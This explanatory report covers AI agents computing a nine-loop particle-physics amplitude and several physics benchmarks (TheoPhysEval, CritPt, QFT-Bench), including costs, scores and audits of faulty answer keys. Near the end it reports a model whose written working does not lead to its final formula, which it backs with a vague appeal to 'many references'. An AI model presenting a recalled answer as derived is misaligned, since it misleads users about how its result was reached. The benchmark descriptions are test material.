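| A few thousand dollars | 张 and 新智元 | Both routes together |

The amplitude alone would have cost $1,000 to $2,000, since either route would have produced it. The few thousand dollars paid for both the amplitude and a cross-check. The $100 covered only one part of the work, which could not have been done without the rest, yet 新智元 goes on to say that Claude broke through the ceiling of theoretical physics with $100 and one prompt.

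Von Hippel's remark that the language model accounted for 90% or more of the computing cost follows from the same figures. If the programs that solved the equations cost $100 to run and the whole calculation cost between $1,000 and $2,000, the model's share was between 90% and 95%. Claude spent days reading, planning, writing code, inspecting the output and fixing errors, and a customer pays for every word a model reads or writes.

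The model's share of the cost depends heavily on the price of CPU time. Ninety-six CPUs running for a week use about 16,000 CPU-hours, so $100 works out to roughly 0.6 cents an hour, which is cheap for the market. The large cloud companies have typically charged around four cents an hour on demand. At that price the programs would have cost about $650, and the model's share would have been between 58% and 75%. The calculation would still have been affordable, but the contrast that struck von Hippel would have been much smaller.

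Von Hippel's estimate that the job would have taken a tenth of the computing power with a human programmer is really a comparison of money spent. The price of a language model includes the company's margin and some of the cost of developing it, and the model runs on different chips from SymPy. The comparison also leaves out the human programmer's pay. A month of a postdoctoral researcher's time costs more than either route did, and writing this code from scratch could easily take longer. For somebody who already has the code, paying a model to write it again would be a waste.

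The figures leave out the time of Anthropic's two physicists, Dixon's two weeks, and any failed attempts. An academic who succeeded once in every three tries at this price would pay $3,000 to $6,000 per result.

Even so, the answer to the budget question is yes. Von Hippel has applied for academic grants that set aside more than this for a year's travel.

### The same calculation with less AI

A few days after hearing from Anthropic, von Hippel learned of a second nine-loop result. It came from Song He, a physicist at the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two students, Xiang Li and Jirong Jing. They put their data for two to nine loops on Zenodo on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, though Claude had finished its calculation first.

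The nine-loop computation built on the group's earlier work. In *Heptagon Symbols at Five Loops and All-Loop Sequences*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had used the bootstrap on seven-particle amplitudes, which need a considerably larger alphabet than six-particle ones. According to 韩 (2026), in *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关*, a China Science Daily newspaper report, the nine-loop work relied on faster algorithms from Zhenjie Li, a former doctoral student of the group who now works with Dixon. Xiang Li and Xuhang Jiang, a former postdoctoral researcher, had turned many of the steps into reusable software.

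Xiang Li and Jing then added an idea of their own. In a bootstrap, physicists can use the symmetries of the answer at the end to filter the candidates. The two students applied the symmetries at every step from the start, which split the problem into smaller pieces that the computer could handle separately. This avoids repeated work and saves so much memory that a single workstation can now construct the enormous spaces of candidate functions.

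Once everything was prepared, the nine-loop programs took under half a day to compute two amplitudes, the one in von Hippel's challenge and the one for the next simplest arrangement of the gluons' spins. After further improvements, the group got both amplitudes at ten loops within a day. They then used the duality to get the form factor at ten loops, which has 538,819,472,142 terms. If the number of terms grew by the same factor from eight to nine loops as from nine to ten, the form factor would have about 30 billion terms at nine loops, in line with Claude's answer.

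Song He's results are symbols, however, and Claude's is the full function. A symbol leaves out constants, so Li₂(z) and Li₂(z) + π²/6 have the same symbol. At 18 integrations, the missing pieces include constants multiplied by functions, and recovering them is a substantial calculation, as it was at eight loops. This is why von Hippel credits the group with "most of the result".

AI had a limited part in this. Dixon says that GPT-6 worked out some of the constraints while people built the overall framework. Song He told Han that AI helped with the tedious algebra of imposing the physical conditions and with automating parts of the process, while the researchers supplied the algorithms and the method. Dixon joked that he had been scooped first by a machine and then by a team of humans and a machine.

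Song He stressed that the half-day figure covers only the running time and excludes the years of theory, programming and data preparation that came before. Claude's several days included writing the programs, but not the years physicists had spent working out and publishing the method.

The parallel result came from a small group that included Jing, who had only just finished an undergraduate degree when he joined the project. With good software and a moderate amount of help from AI, the group could evidently get to nine loops and beyond on ordinary equipment, so people did not face the computational barrier that von Hippel expected either.

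It also provides an independent check, because the two teams used different programs and mostly different methods. Both sets of files are on Zenodo, so a specialist can compare the symbol of Claude's function with Song He's symbol.

### Was any of it a new method?

Dixon and von Hippel both say no. Dixon said that Claude used only methods that he and his collaborators had developed over the years. He called it a great success that a language model could carry out such a complicated recipe and organise the computation, but he thought it would be more profound if language models began to propose new physical principles before people did.

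The best candidate for a new idea is the reduction from 1.85 million unknowns to 76,000. It removed a real obstacle, and Claude apparently found it without being told to look. But it looks like a good refinement of a known technique, because physicists had already published both ingredients, the duality and the symmetries, and Dixon and Liu had shrunk their own eight-loop system by solving it in layers. The amplitude also did not depend on the reduction, since Claude got the same answer directly without it.

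The work was less mechanical than "known recipe" may suggest. A published recipe for seven or eight loops does not explain how to fit a nine-loop calculation into memory, and somebody has to notice when a pattern from lower loops fails, as happened at six loops. Dixon compared such a calculation to building a house of cards or baking a soufflé, because one wrong sign or faulty line of code can ruin all of it. He also said that Claude might know his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his coauthors.

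If either team found a new method, it was probably Song He's students. The more autonomous AI system followed the literature, while the students, who used less AI, changed the procedure by using symmetry at every step. This took them one loop further, and the group plans to build it into a software package called AsymBoot for others to use. 韩's article only outlines the method, so specialists would need a full paper to judge how far it departs from earlier work.

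### How the evidence changed

Von Hippel meant the challenge to test whether an AI can get round a computational limit that specialists take to be real. Call this hypothesis H. How much the success supports it depends almost entirely on how likely an AI *without* this ability was to succeed anyway. Call that probability q. Suppose also that an AI with the ability, if it failed by every other means, would have a probability s of using the ability to solve this particular problem. Then

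P(success | not H) = q

P(success | H) = q + (1 − q)s

and the likelihood ratio is

1 + s(1 − q)/q.

The ratio is very large when q is tiny, but as q grows it falls towards 1 and the success stops being evidence for H. The table shows this for a reader who starts with a 10% belief in H and sets s at 0.3. All the numbers are invented.

| What the reader believes about the known recipe | q | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
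|---|---|---|---|
| It is far too expensive | 0.01 | 31 | 77% |
| There is a 20% chance that it is affordable | 0.13 | 3 | 25% |
| It is affordable | 0.60 | 1.2 | 12% |

The top row shows the challenge as von Hippel framed it in August. If the recipe had really been infeasible, an AI that couldn't get round computational limits could have succeeded only through something like undisclosed help or a mistake in the checking, so success would have been alarming. The bottom row shows the challenge after the programs turned out to cost around $100 to run. An AI that can follow a long recipe would now have a good chance of succeeding, whether or not it can get round computational limits.

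The middle row shows anyone who sets such a challenge that a 20% doubt about von Hippel's premise greatly weakens the test. The ratio falls from 31 to 3, because nearly all of the probability of success without the ability comes from the cases in which the premise is false.

Press coverage can also distort a reader's estimate of q. The eight-loop record had stood for three years when Claude broke it, but an editor's note with 张's report says twelve, which is how long physicists took to get from three loops to eight. A reader who believes the note will imagine a decade of failed attempts and underestimate how likely a careful application of the recipe was to work.

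The same success is strong evidence for a different hypothesis, that an AI can carry out a long and fragile research calculation without scientific guidance. If an AI with this ability would succeed at nine loops 60% of the time and one without it 2% of the time, success is 30 times as likely with the ability as without it. Someone who had put the probability that the AI has this ability at 20% should then raise it to 88%.

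Von Hippel was not very surprised, because he had been following what people did with these systems and already thought that the good ones could execute this kind of recipe consistently. Under the rule, the same ratio of 30 adds less than ten percentage points for someone who starts at 90%. He expected people who had followed the field less closely to be more surprised, and they should be if they started with a lower probability.

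His advice on 4gravitons fits this reading. He says AI can probably solve a problem that you cannot if you think someone with expertise in another field or better programming skills could. He excludes quantum gravity because he thinks the disagreement there is about which unwelcome consequences to accept, not about technical skill. He also doubts that Anthropic could have done the nine-loop calculation six months earlier, and says anyone who expects progress to stop at this level needs an argument for it.

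### How far to trust the account

Anthropic chose the problem, ran the model, and paid von Hippel to write about it. He disclosed the payment and explained it on 4gravitons. He is a freelance writer with no salary, and he charged about the middle of the range that journalism would have paid for the same time. Anthropic could propose only light edits. He signed nothing, not even a confidentiality agreement, so that he could tell readers if the company pressured him. He says Anthropic asked for some clarifications and more scientific detail, and that he did not change his conclusions.

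Those conclusions are some evidence of his independence, because someone writing a promotional article would be unlikely to stress that the recipe was already known, that another group had done most of the calculation with much less AI, and that he had learned little about the larger questions.

More seriously, von Hippel had not seen the logs of the run. He found the physicists convincing because they could look up details on the spot when he asked and did not seem to be pushing a polished message. These are reasonable grounds for believing them, but they amount only to an impression from conversation.

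The amplitude can be verified without the logs, because the files are public and Dixon has checked them, but judging whether the run was autonomous depends heavily on the logs. Suppose a sceptical reader thinks that hidden scientific guidance, or something similar, would have let an AI without the ability succeed 10% of the time instead of 2%. The likelihood ratio for the second hypothesis then drops from 30 to 6, and a reader who began at 20% ends at 60% instead of 88%. The cost figures are also open to doubt, because an unreported failed run would raise them. Publishing the logs and a list of all the attempts would resolve most of these doubts.

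Von Hippel's main reply is that Anthropic did not use an internal model, so other scientists can try similar problems on the same system and would soon discover any exaggeration. But 新智元 says that Fable 5.1 became public on 1 September, the day Dixon received the result, so Anthropic's physicists must have had the model a little before anyone outside could use it. The reply still holds if the physicists used the released version.

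Repeating the nine-loop run would no longer be a fair test, because an agent with web access can now download the answer from Zenodo. Anyone repeating it would have to block that access and use a model whose training ended before September 2026, or else choose a neighbouring problem. Song He's group has published only the symbols for the second six-particle amplitude at nine loops and for both amplitudes at ten. Computing the full functions would be a natural next challenge, and the symbols could be used to check most of the answer.

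## TheoPhysEval: fifty unpublished calculations with one right answer each

The nine-loop amplitude was a single calculation. TheoPhysEval, which Chandra and colleagues released in October 2026, contains fifty unpublished physics problems, and they tested five agents on it. Academic physicists wrote the problems, so no AI company could pick one that suited its model, as Anthropic was free to do with von Hippel's list. One of the project's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, but Google's agent came third.

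### Where the problems came from

The organisers asked specialists for problems from current research with known solutions that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. These conditions exclude most of what physicists are working on at any moment, because the physicists hope to publish it soon. The organisers also advised contributors to publish any important result instead of submitting it.

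Some contributors used results from their research notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, they took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed a parameter so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. This is little work for the contributors because they already have the code, but anyone else has to reconstruct the calculation first. Supervisors often set such exercises for new graduate students, and researchers sometimes turn one into a minor paper.

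Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because the solver uses known techniques to extend an existing result. The answers are new, and a few might be publishable, but the organisers did not want significant results and did not ask for new methods. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can apply known techniques reliably across many specialties, which a single calculation such as the nine-loop amplitude cannot show.

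Test designers often discard problems that current AI systems can already solve, which keeps scores low but means they cover only the problems that remain. TheoPhysEval's organisers kept such problems, so their scores better reflect performance on ordinary research calculations. The fifty problems are still not a random sample, because the organisers invited people they knew and some fields produce hard calculations with checkable answers more readily than others. Quantum field theory supplied seven problems and particle physics two. Ten came from classical physics, random processes and biology, including one on the best strategy for two viruses competing to infect the same bacteria.

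All the runs were autonomous, but the prompts vary widely in how much guidance they give. One reads like an informal email to a colleague. The prompts for a set of four linked problems, in which the agent builds a program to calculate the electronic structure of a crystal, run to several pages. They come with the relevant papers, specify most of the technical choices and include a warning that some natural ways of setting up the equations give badly wrong energies.

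### Turning formulas into numbers

Physicists usually give the answer to a calculation as a formula, and the same formula can be written in many ways. A language model could judge whether the agent's formula matches the expert's, but it might make mistakes. The organisers instead supplied values for the quantities in the formula, along with some irrelevant values, and asked for a number.

One contributor, for example, asked for the rate at which axions (hypothetical light particles) turn into photons by scattering off the electrons in a solid. In their version, the organisers specified a material that can absorb energy only in lumps of 16.6 electronvolts, and asked for the rate at axion masses of 25 and 15 electronvolts. Nobody could guess the rate at 25 electronvolts. The rate at 15 should be zero, because a slow axion of that mass does not carry enough energy to excite the material. An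 agent that puts the values into a formula without checking this could easily miss it.

The precaution seems worthwhile. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic grader that gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer expressed the same value as √6P/18.

Numerical answers can still be ambiguous. After the final runs, the organisers found that some prompts had left a convention open, and they accepted the answers that followed from each convention the agents had chosen. A few answers are also easier to guess than the rest. For example, one problem asks how many independent structures appear in a certain formula for a four-quark particle, so the answer is a whole number.

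### The Page time of a black string

The black-hole calculation described earlier as a known recipe shows how much work a short prompt can require. The task is to calculate a "Page time" in a model from *Information Transfer with a Gravitating Bath* (Geng, Karch and colleagues, 2020).

A black hole's radiation is entangled with what stays behind, and physicists measure this entanglement with an entropy. Stephen Hawking's calculations implied that the entropy keeps rising, which would mean that black holes destroy information. If quantum mechanics is right, the entropy has to stop rising at some point, called the Page time after the physicist Don Page.

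The model contains two branes, which are lower-dimensional worlds inside a larger curved space, and they meet along an edge called the defect. A black string, which is a black hole stretched out along the extra dimension, passes through both branes, so each brane contains a black hole. The entropy between two parts of this system is proportional to the area of the smallest suitable surface attached to the defect, and there are two candidates:

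- The Hartman–Maldacena surface runs from the defect through the inside of the black string to a matching defect on the other side. The inside stretches as time passes, so the area keeps growing.
- The island surface runs from the defect to one of the branes. Its area stays constant.

At first the Hartman–Maldacena surface has a smaller area than the island surface, and the entropy rises. At the Page time the Hartman–Maldacena surface becomes the larger of the two, and from then on the entropy stays level.

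Geng and colleagues worked out the numbers mainly for a five-dimensional space. The problem asks for four dimensions, with both branes at an angle of π/10. To see what has to change, let u be the distance from the defect and μ the angle around it, in units that put the black string's horizon at u = 1. An island surface is then a curve u(μ), extended along the remaining directions, and its area is proportional to

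A = ∫ (u sin μ)⁻ᵖ √(u² + u′²/(1 − uᵖ)) dμ

where u′ is the slope du/dμ. The exponent p is 3 in five dimensions and 2 in four.

The solver has to find the curve that minimises A. This gives a differential equation that has no solution in closed form and breaks down at the defect, where u is zero and the area is infinite. The way round this is to expand the solution as a series there:

μ = π/2 + c uᵖ + …

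This leaves one unknown number, c. The solver guesses c, follows the curve numerically until it hits the brane, and checks whether it arrives at a right angle, as a minimal surface must. If it does not, the solver adjusts c and tries again, a procedure called shooting. Finally, the solver computes how the area of the Hartman–Maldacena surface grows and finds when it equals the area of the surface that ends on the brane. Both areas are infinite at the defect, so only their difference is meaningful.

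Suvrat Raju, an author of the 2020 paper and the project's other coordinator, took about a day to adapt the old calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, only a few other experts knew both the physics and the numerical techniques, and that those experts would have needed several days.

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved the problem both with and without web search. GPT-6 Astra's run with web search cost $1.78 in language model usage. The other three agents failed both times. With web search, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used formulas from the right paper but left them in their five-dimensional form, which in the notation above means using p = 3 instead of p = 2. Without web search, these two and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model, minimised the length of a curve instead of the area of a surface, which amounts to replacing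 the first p in the formula with 1.

These mistakes are hard to notice without the reference answer. The wrong exponent still gives a plausible equation and a definite Page time, so a user would have to redo the derivation to find the error.

### Scores and costs

The organisers ran every agent once on each of two tracks, realistic and isolated. Agents could run programs on both tracks but could search the web only on the realistic one. The table gives the number of problems solved out of fifty, the price of the language model for the whole set, and the number of tokens used. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Most of those counted here are an agent's own earlier work, which it rereads at every step.

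| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost with web search | Cost without | Tokens with web search (millions) | Tokens without (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 | $95 | 37 | 25 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 | $275 | 211 | 228 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 | $90 | 607 | 594 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 | $36 | 1,026 | 834 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 | $371 | 972 | 1,116 |

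GLM's costs are at list prices. The organisers actually paid $180 for both tracks through a subscription.

Astra solved the most problems and used by far the fewest tokens. DeepSeek with web search used 27 times as many tokens and solved little more than half the problems. On the Page-time problem alone, it used 152 million tokens, about 290 times as many as Astra, and still got the wrong answer. DeepSeek cost the least per correct answer, $1.39 against Astra's $2.37, because its tokens are so cheap. But the saving is doubtful in practice, because 23 of its 50 answers were wrong and someone would have to identify them.

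The organisers recorded spending but did not cap it. They limited time to eight hours for most problems and twenty hours in total for the electronic-structure set. Each agent had a small rented computer with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory. The costs in the table exclude the computer rental, but such a machine costs only a few cents an hour.

The cost of each problem can be used to estimate the effect of a spending limit per problem. With web search, Astra's most expensive problem, which concerned particles drifting around a pair of vortices, cost $10.30, so a higher limit would have made no difference. Six of the problems it solved cost more than $5. With a $5 limit it would have solved 43, assuming the limit did not change how it worked.

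### How much a single run can tell

An agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and each agent had only one attempt per track. If the fifty problems were a random sample, a score of 49 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 89% to almost 100%. The gap between Astra and Opus with web search is also uncertain. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved and three more, but when two equally good agents differ on three problems, the same agent will solve all three a quarter of the time.

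Results on individual problems changed more between tracks than the totals did. Opus scored 46 on both tracks, but it solved two problems only with web search and two others only without it. Without web search, GLM gained eleven problems and lost six, for a net gain of five. Four of the eleven were linked electronic-structure problems, which GLM had missed on the realistic track because it made a sign error early in the set and carried it through all four. The fifty problems are therefore not all independent tests, which widens the uncertainty further.

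A comparison over time is less sensitive to this kind of noise. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, by Chung, Gao and colleagues, reported that the research-level problems in its collection were "mostly unsolved" by the best models. The problems and conditions were different, so the two results do not give a precise rate of progress. But even the low end of Astra's range is a very large improvement in twenty months.

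### Memory and web search

Web search made little difference to most scores. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Their best example is a problem about a spacetime that closely resembles a black hole but has no horizon. The prompt identifies the spacetime by the number of a 2016 paper and a list of parameters such as k = 1, m = 0 and n = 3. A person would have to open the paper to learn what the letters mean before starting the calculation. Astra and Opus both solved it without web search.

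This is memory of the method. As far as the organisers know, the answers were not public when the agents ran, although one appeared soon afterwards as part of a larger study. Nearly every problem adapted from a paper is contaminated in the broad sense of the word. This is deliberate, and would matter only if the set were meant to test for new methods.

The answers may also have leaked. Some contributors used AI tools when working out their solutions, and the organisers cannot rule out that this material reached a model. An expert who relied on a model's reasoning might also have copied one of its mistakes into the reference answer, and an agent that made the same mistake would then get credit for it.

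The three problems that Astra solved only with web search are weak evidence that it needed to look something up. Without search, it may have stopped too early. It wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible, and on all three it used less than a fifth of the tokens it used on the realistic track. One of the three asks whether two quantum theories are equivalent and how many steps connect them, and its prompt contains all the data needed.

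Access to the literature can even hurt. On the problem about particles and vortices, Opus took the starting conditions from a related paper although the prompt specified different ones. It did not make this mistake without web search. Gemini and GLM made the same kind of error with the Page time. A test built from altered versions of published calculations is a good way to catch agents that find the right source and then copy too much of it.

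### The problem that no agent solved

One problem shows a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The equation must be an autonomous differential equation, which means that time does not appear in it explicitly. It must have no derivative of order higher than one, at most five terms, and round coefficients between −1,000 and 1,000. The contributor's solution is

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

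with f equal to −1.1 from t = −1 until t = 0, and almost exactly zero at t = 0.

Two features make the equation hard to find. D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which extend the ordinary derivative to orders between zero and one and depend on the curve's whole history since t = 0. The term f(t − 1) is a delay, so the slope at time t depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. During the first unit of time the delayed value is −1.1, so the last two terms, 500 × (−1.1) and 550, cancel exactly and the curve hardly moves. At t = 1 the delayed value jumps to almost zero and the slope jumps by about 550. A solver could take the jump in slope as a clue that the equation contains a delay.

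Many physicists would not call this a differential equation, and Chandra and colleagues accept that the problem may seem unfair. They kept it because researchers sometimes have to work backwards from imprecise data and relax their starting assumptions. The answer is not unique, and the organisers would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well by eye. They had told the agents to answer 0 if they thought no equation existed.

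With web search, Astra spent 42 cents on this problem, less than on any other in the set. Opus spent $16.72 and also failed, so more effort was evidently not enough. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not search thoroughly for the coefficients. It seems to have come close to the right idea without pursuing it, and feedback from a person might have corrected that.

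### When the expert is wrong

Astra's score rose by several problems when the experts corrected their own solutions. The corrected score is more trustworthy than the original, but the checking was one-sided. Somebody looked again when Astra and an expert disagreed, but nobody had the same reason to when they agreed, so a shared mistake would have survived. The corrections could therefore raise Astra's score but were unlikely to lower it. Shared mistakes are probably rare, since two separate calculations seldom produce the same wrong long decimal, but they are more likely if the expert had used AI.

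Faulty reference answers are common in physics tests. Ansari and colleagues had faculty and graduate researchers audit six collections of problems and found that most of the supposed errors came from a bad question, a wrong reference answer or a faulty grader. In the three collections drawn from public exercises and examinations, 148 of the 152 supposed errors did. For four of the six collections, the auditors looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so their checking was also one-sided. They did not restrict themselves this way for CMT-Benchmark, a set of fifty problems on the theory of solids and other condensed matter. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61% to 87%. Errors of this kind may explain part of the gap between TheoPhysEval's scores and the much lower ones published for CritPt, another set of research-level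 problems.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. Specialists made several errors in their own subfields, while Astra, working across all of them, failed on only one doubtful problem. But the project did not test people under the same conditions as the agents. Some of the reference solutions came from notes not prepared for publication, and physicists check a result more carefully before publishing it. The figures for how long the problems would take an expert are also mostly estimates.

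### Why there had been no breakthrough in physics

By October 2026, agents had solved several important open problems in mathematics, but Chandra and colleagues knew of no comparable breakthrough by agents in theoretical physics. The lack of one needs explaining, given how well the agents calculate.

Their explanation is that physicists calculate only after they have constructed a theory, decided what is worth asking about it, and turned that question into something they can calculate. An agent can be excellent at the calculation and poor at the earlier steps. Mathematics may suit agents better because a famous conjecture is a question that has already been chosen and stated precisely. Another possibility is that AI companies have spent more on mathematics, where a formal proof can settle whether they have succeeded.

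TheoPhysEval cannot show which of these explanations is right, because it tests only the calculation. The physicists' views on the earlier stages come from their own experience and from conversations. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is equally interesting, and in their experience current agents are not good at this. They also find that agents lack physicists' shared sense of which problems are interesting. When asked for new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that a person might not care about. The physicists say that they cannot quantify any of this, that other researchers may have had different experiences, and that they are not predicting what AI will be able to do later.

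Some measured evidence supports this. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), released in November, contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. An agent has to review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. It passes only if the results are correct and the work meets the standards the experts set. The test covered 22 models, some in more than one set-up, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). A manual review of the attempts found that the best agents' main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and that gaps in knowledge and mistakes in execution mattered less.

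The gap between 98% and 27% does not measure a lack of taste. The tasks in *FrontierPhysics* are longer, and an attempt fails if it misses a single requirement, so many small weaknesses could produce a low score. Poor rigour is also a different fault from poor taste, and Astra's results on TheoPhysEval gave no reason to expect it. In both tests, a physicist has already chosen the problem. Testing the claim about taste would require letting agents propose their own problems, mixing these with problems proposed by physicists, and asking specialists which ones they would want to work on, without telling them which came from agents.

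## CritPt, QFT-Bench and PHYRD: what a final-answer score leaves out

Published scores on research-level physics calculations differed widely in autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of TheoPhysEval, but GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model only about two months older, scored 32% on a similar test called CritPt. A newer model should do somewhat better, but a threefold difference needs another explanation. CritPt's problems do not seem to be harder, since Chandra and colleagues looked through them and thought their own were more advanced on average. They suggested instead that the marking might be faulty, citing the audit by Ansari and colleagues and one other audit.

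### How CritPt works

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that more than 50 physicists wrote from their own research. It contains 71 challenges, each about as hard as the warm-up project a supervisor might give a new graduate student. The organisers broke the challenges into 190 simpler checkpoints, which show how far a model can get when it cannot finish one. According to Epoch AI, experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge.

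Many results in physics are 0, 1/2 or π regardless of the details, so a model can often guess them. The contributors therefore asked for quantities that depend on the details, such as decimals to several places, large whole numbers or long formulas. When they couldn't avoid yes-or-no questions, they grouped several together and gave credit only if every answer was right.

Scripts grade the answers, comparing numbers within a tolerance that the experts set and formulas using SymPy, the algebra library that Claude used for the nine-loop amplitude. If a formula has too many equivalent forms, the model must instead return a short program, which the scripts run on test cases. The organisers published one challenge with its solution and kept the answers to the other 70 secret to prevent contamination.

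In 2025 the best model, GPT-5, averaged 5.7%, or 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has since tested newer models with the organisers' grading server and is the source of the 32% figure for GPT-5.6-Sol.

### Why the scores were so low

Ansari and colleagues audited 56 of the 70 challenges. They could not see the official answers, so a specialist solved each problem and compared the model's answers with that solution. The table shows their scores beside the earlier ones, each averaged over several attempts.

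| Model | Who ran it and how | Challenges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Artificial Analysis, no agent software | 70 | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Ansari and colleagues, with tools, original wording | 56 | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Ansari and colleagues, with tools, repaired wording | 54 | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis, no agent software | 70 | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ansari and colleagues, no tools, repaired wording | 54 | 54.6% |

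An easier selection of challenges cannot explain the jump from 32% to 83%. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges is about 23 successes. Even if all 23 were among the 56 audited challenges, the score on those 56 would be only about 40%.

Tools probably explain part of the difference. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-5.6-Sol no agent software, while Ansari and colleagues let it run programs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score tripled even though it had no tools either time.

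Bad wording accounts for surprisingly few of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures. The specialists found faults in 21 of the 56 challenges, but repairing 19 and dropping the other two raised the model's score by only five points. One faulty challenge asked for the lowest energy of a grid of interacting quantum spins without giving the formula for the energy. Some physicists write that formula with Pauli matrices and others with spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the energies differ by a factor of four.

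Ansari and colleagues think that differences in evaluation, the remaining explanation, account for most of the gap. The official answers could be wrong, or the marking scripts could be rejecting correct ones. Outsiders cannot tell which, because CritPt's answers are kept secret to prevent contamination and the server returns only a total score.

The audit could be wrong too. Only one specialist checked each challenge, and the specialists could use AI tools, so some may have made the same mistake as the model. An audit by Anthropic lends some support to the findings, though the company has an interest in high scores. It corrected 31 problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4%. The CritPt organisers have released a revised version, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a "hard subset" of it among the tests in the company's overall index,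 so future scores will not be comparable with the old 32%.

### Wrong answer keys

Both audits that Chandra and colleagues cite also examined physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) read 99 of them closely and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or unphysical. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of 202 questions. Their count is higher partly because it includes questions that are ambiguous or leave out a necessary assumption.

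Some of the mistakes are plain. One question concerns the apparent angles between four stars and asks for the value of

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

The official answer was −√2. But a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator of this fraction can be negative. The question's author made an arithmetic error in the last line, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on this collection rose from 47% to 79%. The removal alone would account for the rise, because the model had been getting the equivalent of about 95 questions right, and 95 out of the remaining 116 is 82%. The higher score therefore depends on the judgement that those 86 questions were faulty, which was not always clear. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the questions that the model had failed, and in 13 cases they disagreed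 about whether the question or the model was at fault, so a third reviewer decided.

A very hard test tends to accumulate faulty questions. Suppose a fraction f of the questions is faulty, a model always fails those, and it solves a fraction p of the sound ones. The share of its failures that are really the test's fault is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p))

If 10% of the questions are faulty, they account for 18% of the failures of a model that solves half of the sound questions, and 69% of the failures of a model that solves 95% of them. Better models therefore make faulty questions easier to find, because a larger share of their failures comes from those questions.

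The same arithmetic applies when test writers keep the questions that current models fail. For *CMT-Benchmark*, Pan, Roggeveen and colleagues (2025) let contributors try draft questions on several models and make the questions harder. A second expert reviewed any question that every model failed. In the final evaluation, 18 of the 50 problems were solved by none of the 17 models, which Pan and colleagues took as evidence of gaps in the models' physical reasoning. Since the later audit found 30 of the 50 faulty, some of those 18 probably had no correct answer that matched the key.

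A wrong answer key can also mislead an AI that is checking the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models written solutions and asked them to find the first false step. When a solution was wrong and the prompt falsely labeled its final answer as correct, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When a solution was sound and the prompt labeled a wrong answer as correct, they reported an error 58 points more often. In 83% of those new reports, they blamed a sound step in the middle of the derivation.

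### QFT-Bench: right answers with unsupported reasoning

QFT-Bench tests AI models on quantum field theory, the framework physicists use to describe particles and forces. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted its 75 problems, which range from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions, and tested 39 models on them in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1-Sol got every problem right.

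The grading shows how much a score can depend on the software. SymPy first compares the model's formula with the reference answer. If it cannot confirm a match, Claude Opus 5 judges whether they are equivalent. With SymPy alone, GPT-6.1-Sol would have scored 68%. Three human experts who checked 60 responses agreed with Opus 5's verdict on correctness 98% of the time, so most of the answers that SymPy failed to recognise were probably right. CritPt's scripts are more specialised, but this result makes it more plausible that they reject some correct formulas.

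Liu and colleagues also checked whether the written working supported the answer. They gave Opus 5 each response with the reference solution and had it choose one of three labels: the working supports the final answer, it does not, or there is too little of it to judge. On average across all 39 models, the working did not support 7.2% of correct answers. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for Meta's older Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

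One of the unsupported answers came from Claude Opus 4.6. The problem describes a theory of two fields that depends on a number λ, and asks for its central charge c, a number that physicists use to classify such theories. With the signs multiplied out, the model's working leads to

c/2 = λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1)

The right-hand side is the square of λ − (λ − 1), which is 1, so c would be 2 for every λ. The response then mentions careful sign tracking "which many references confirm" and gives

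c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2

The formula is correct, but nothing in the working leads to it. At λ = 2 it gives −26, one of the best-known numbers in string theory, so the model very likely reproduced the formula from its training data.

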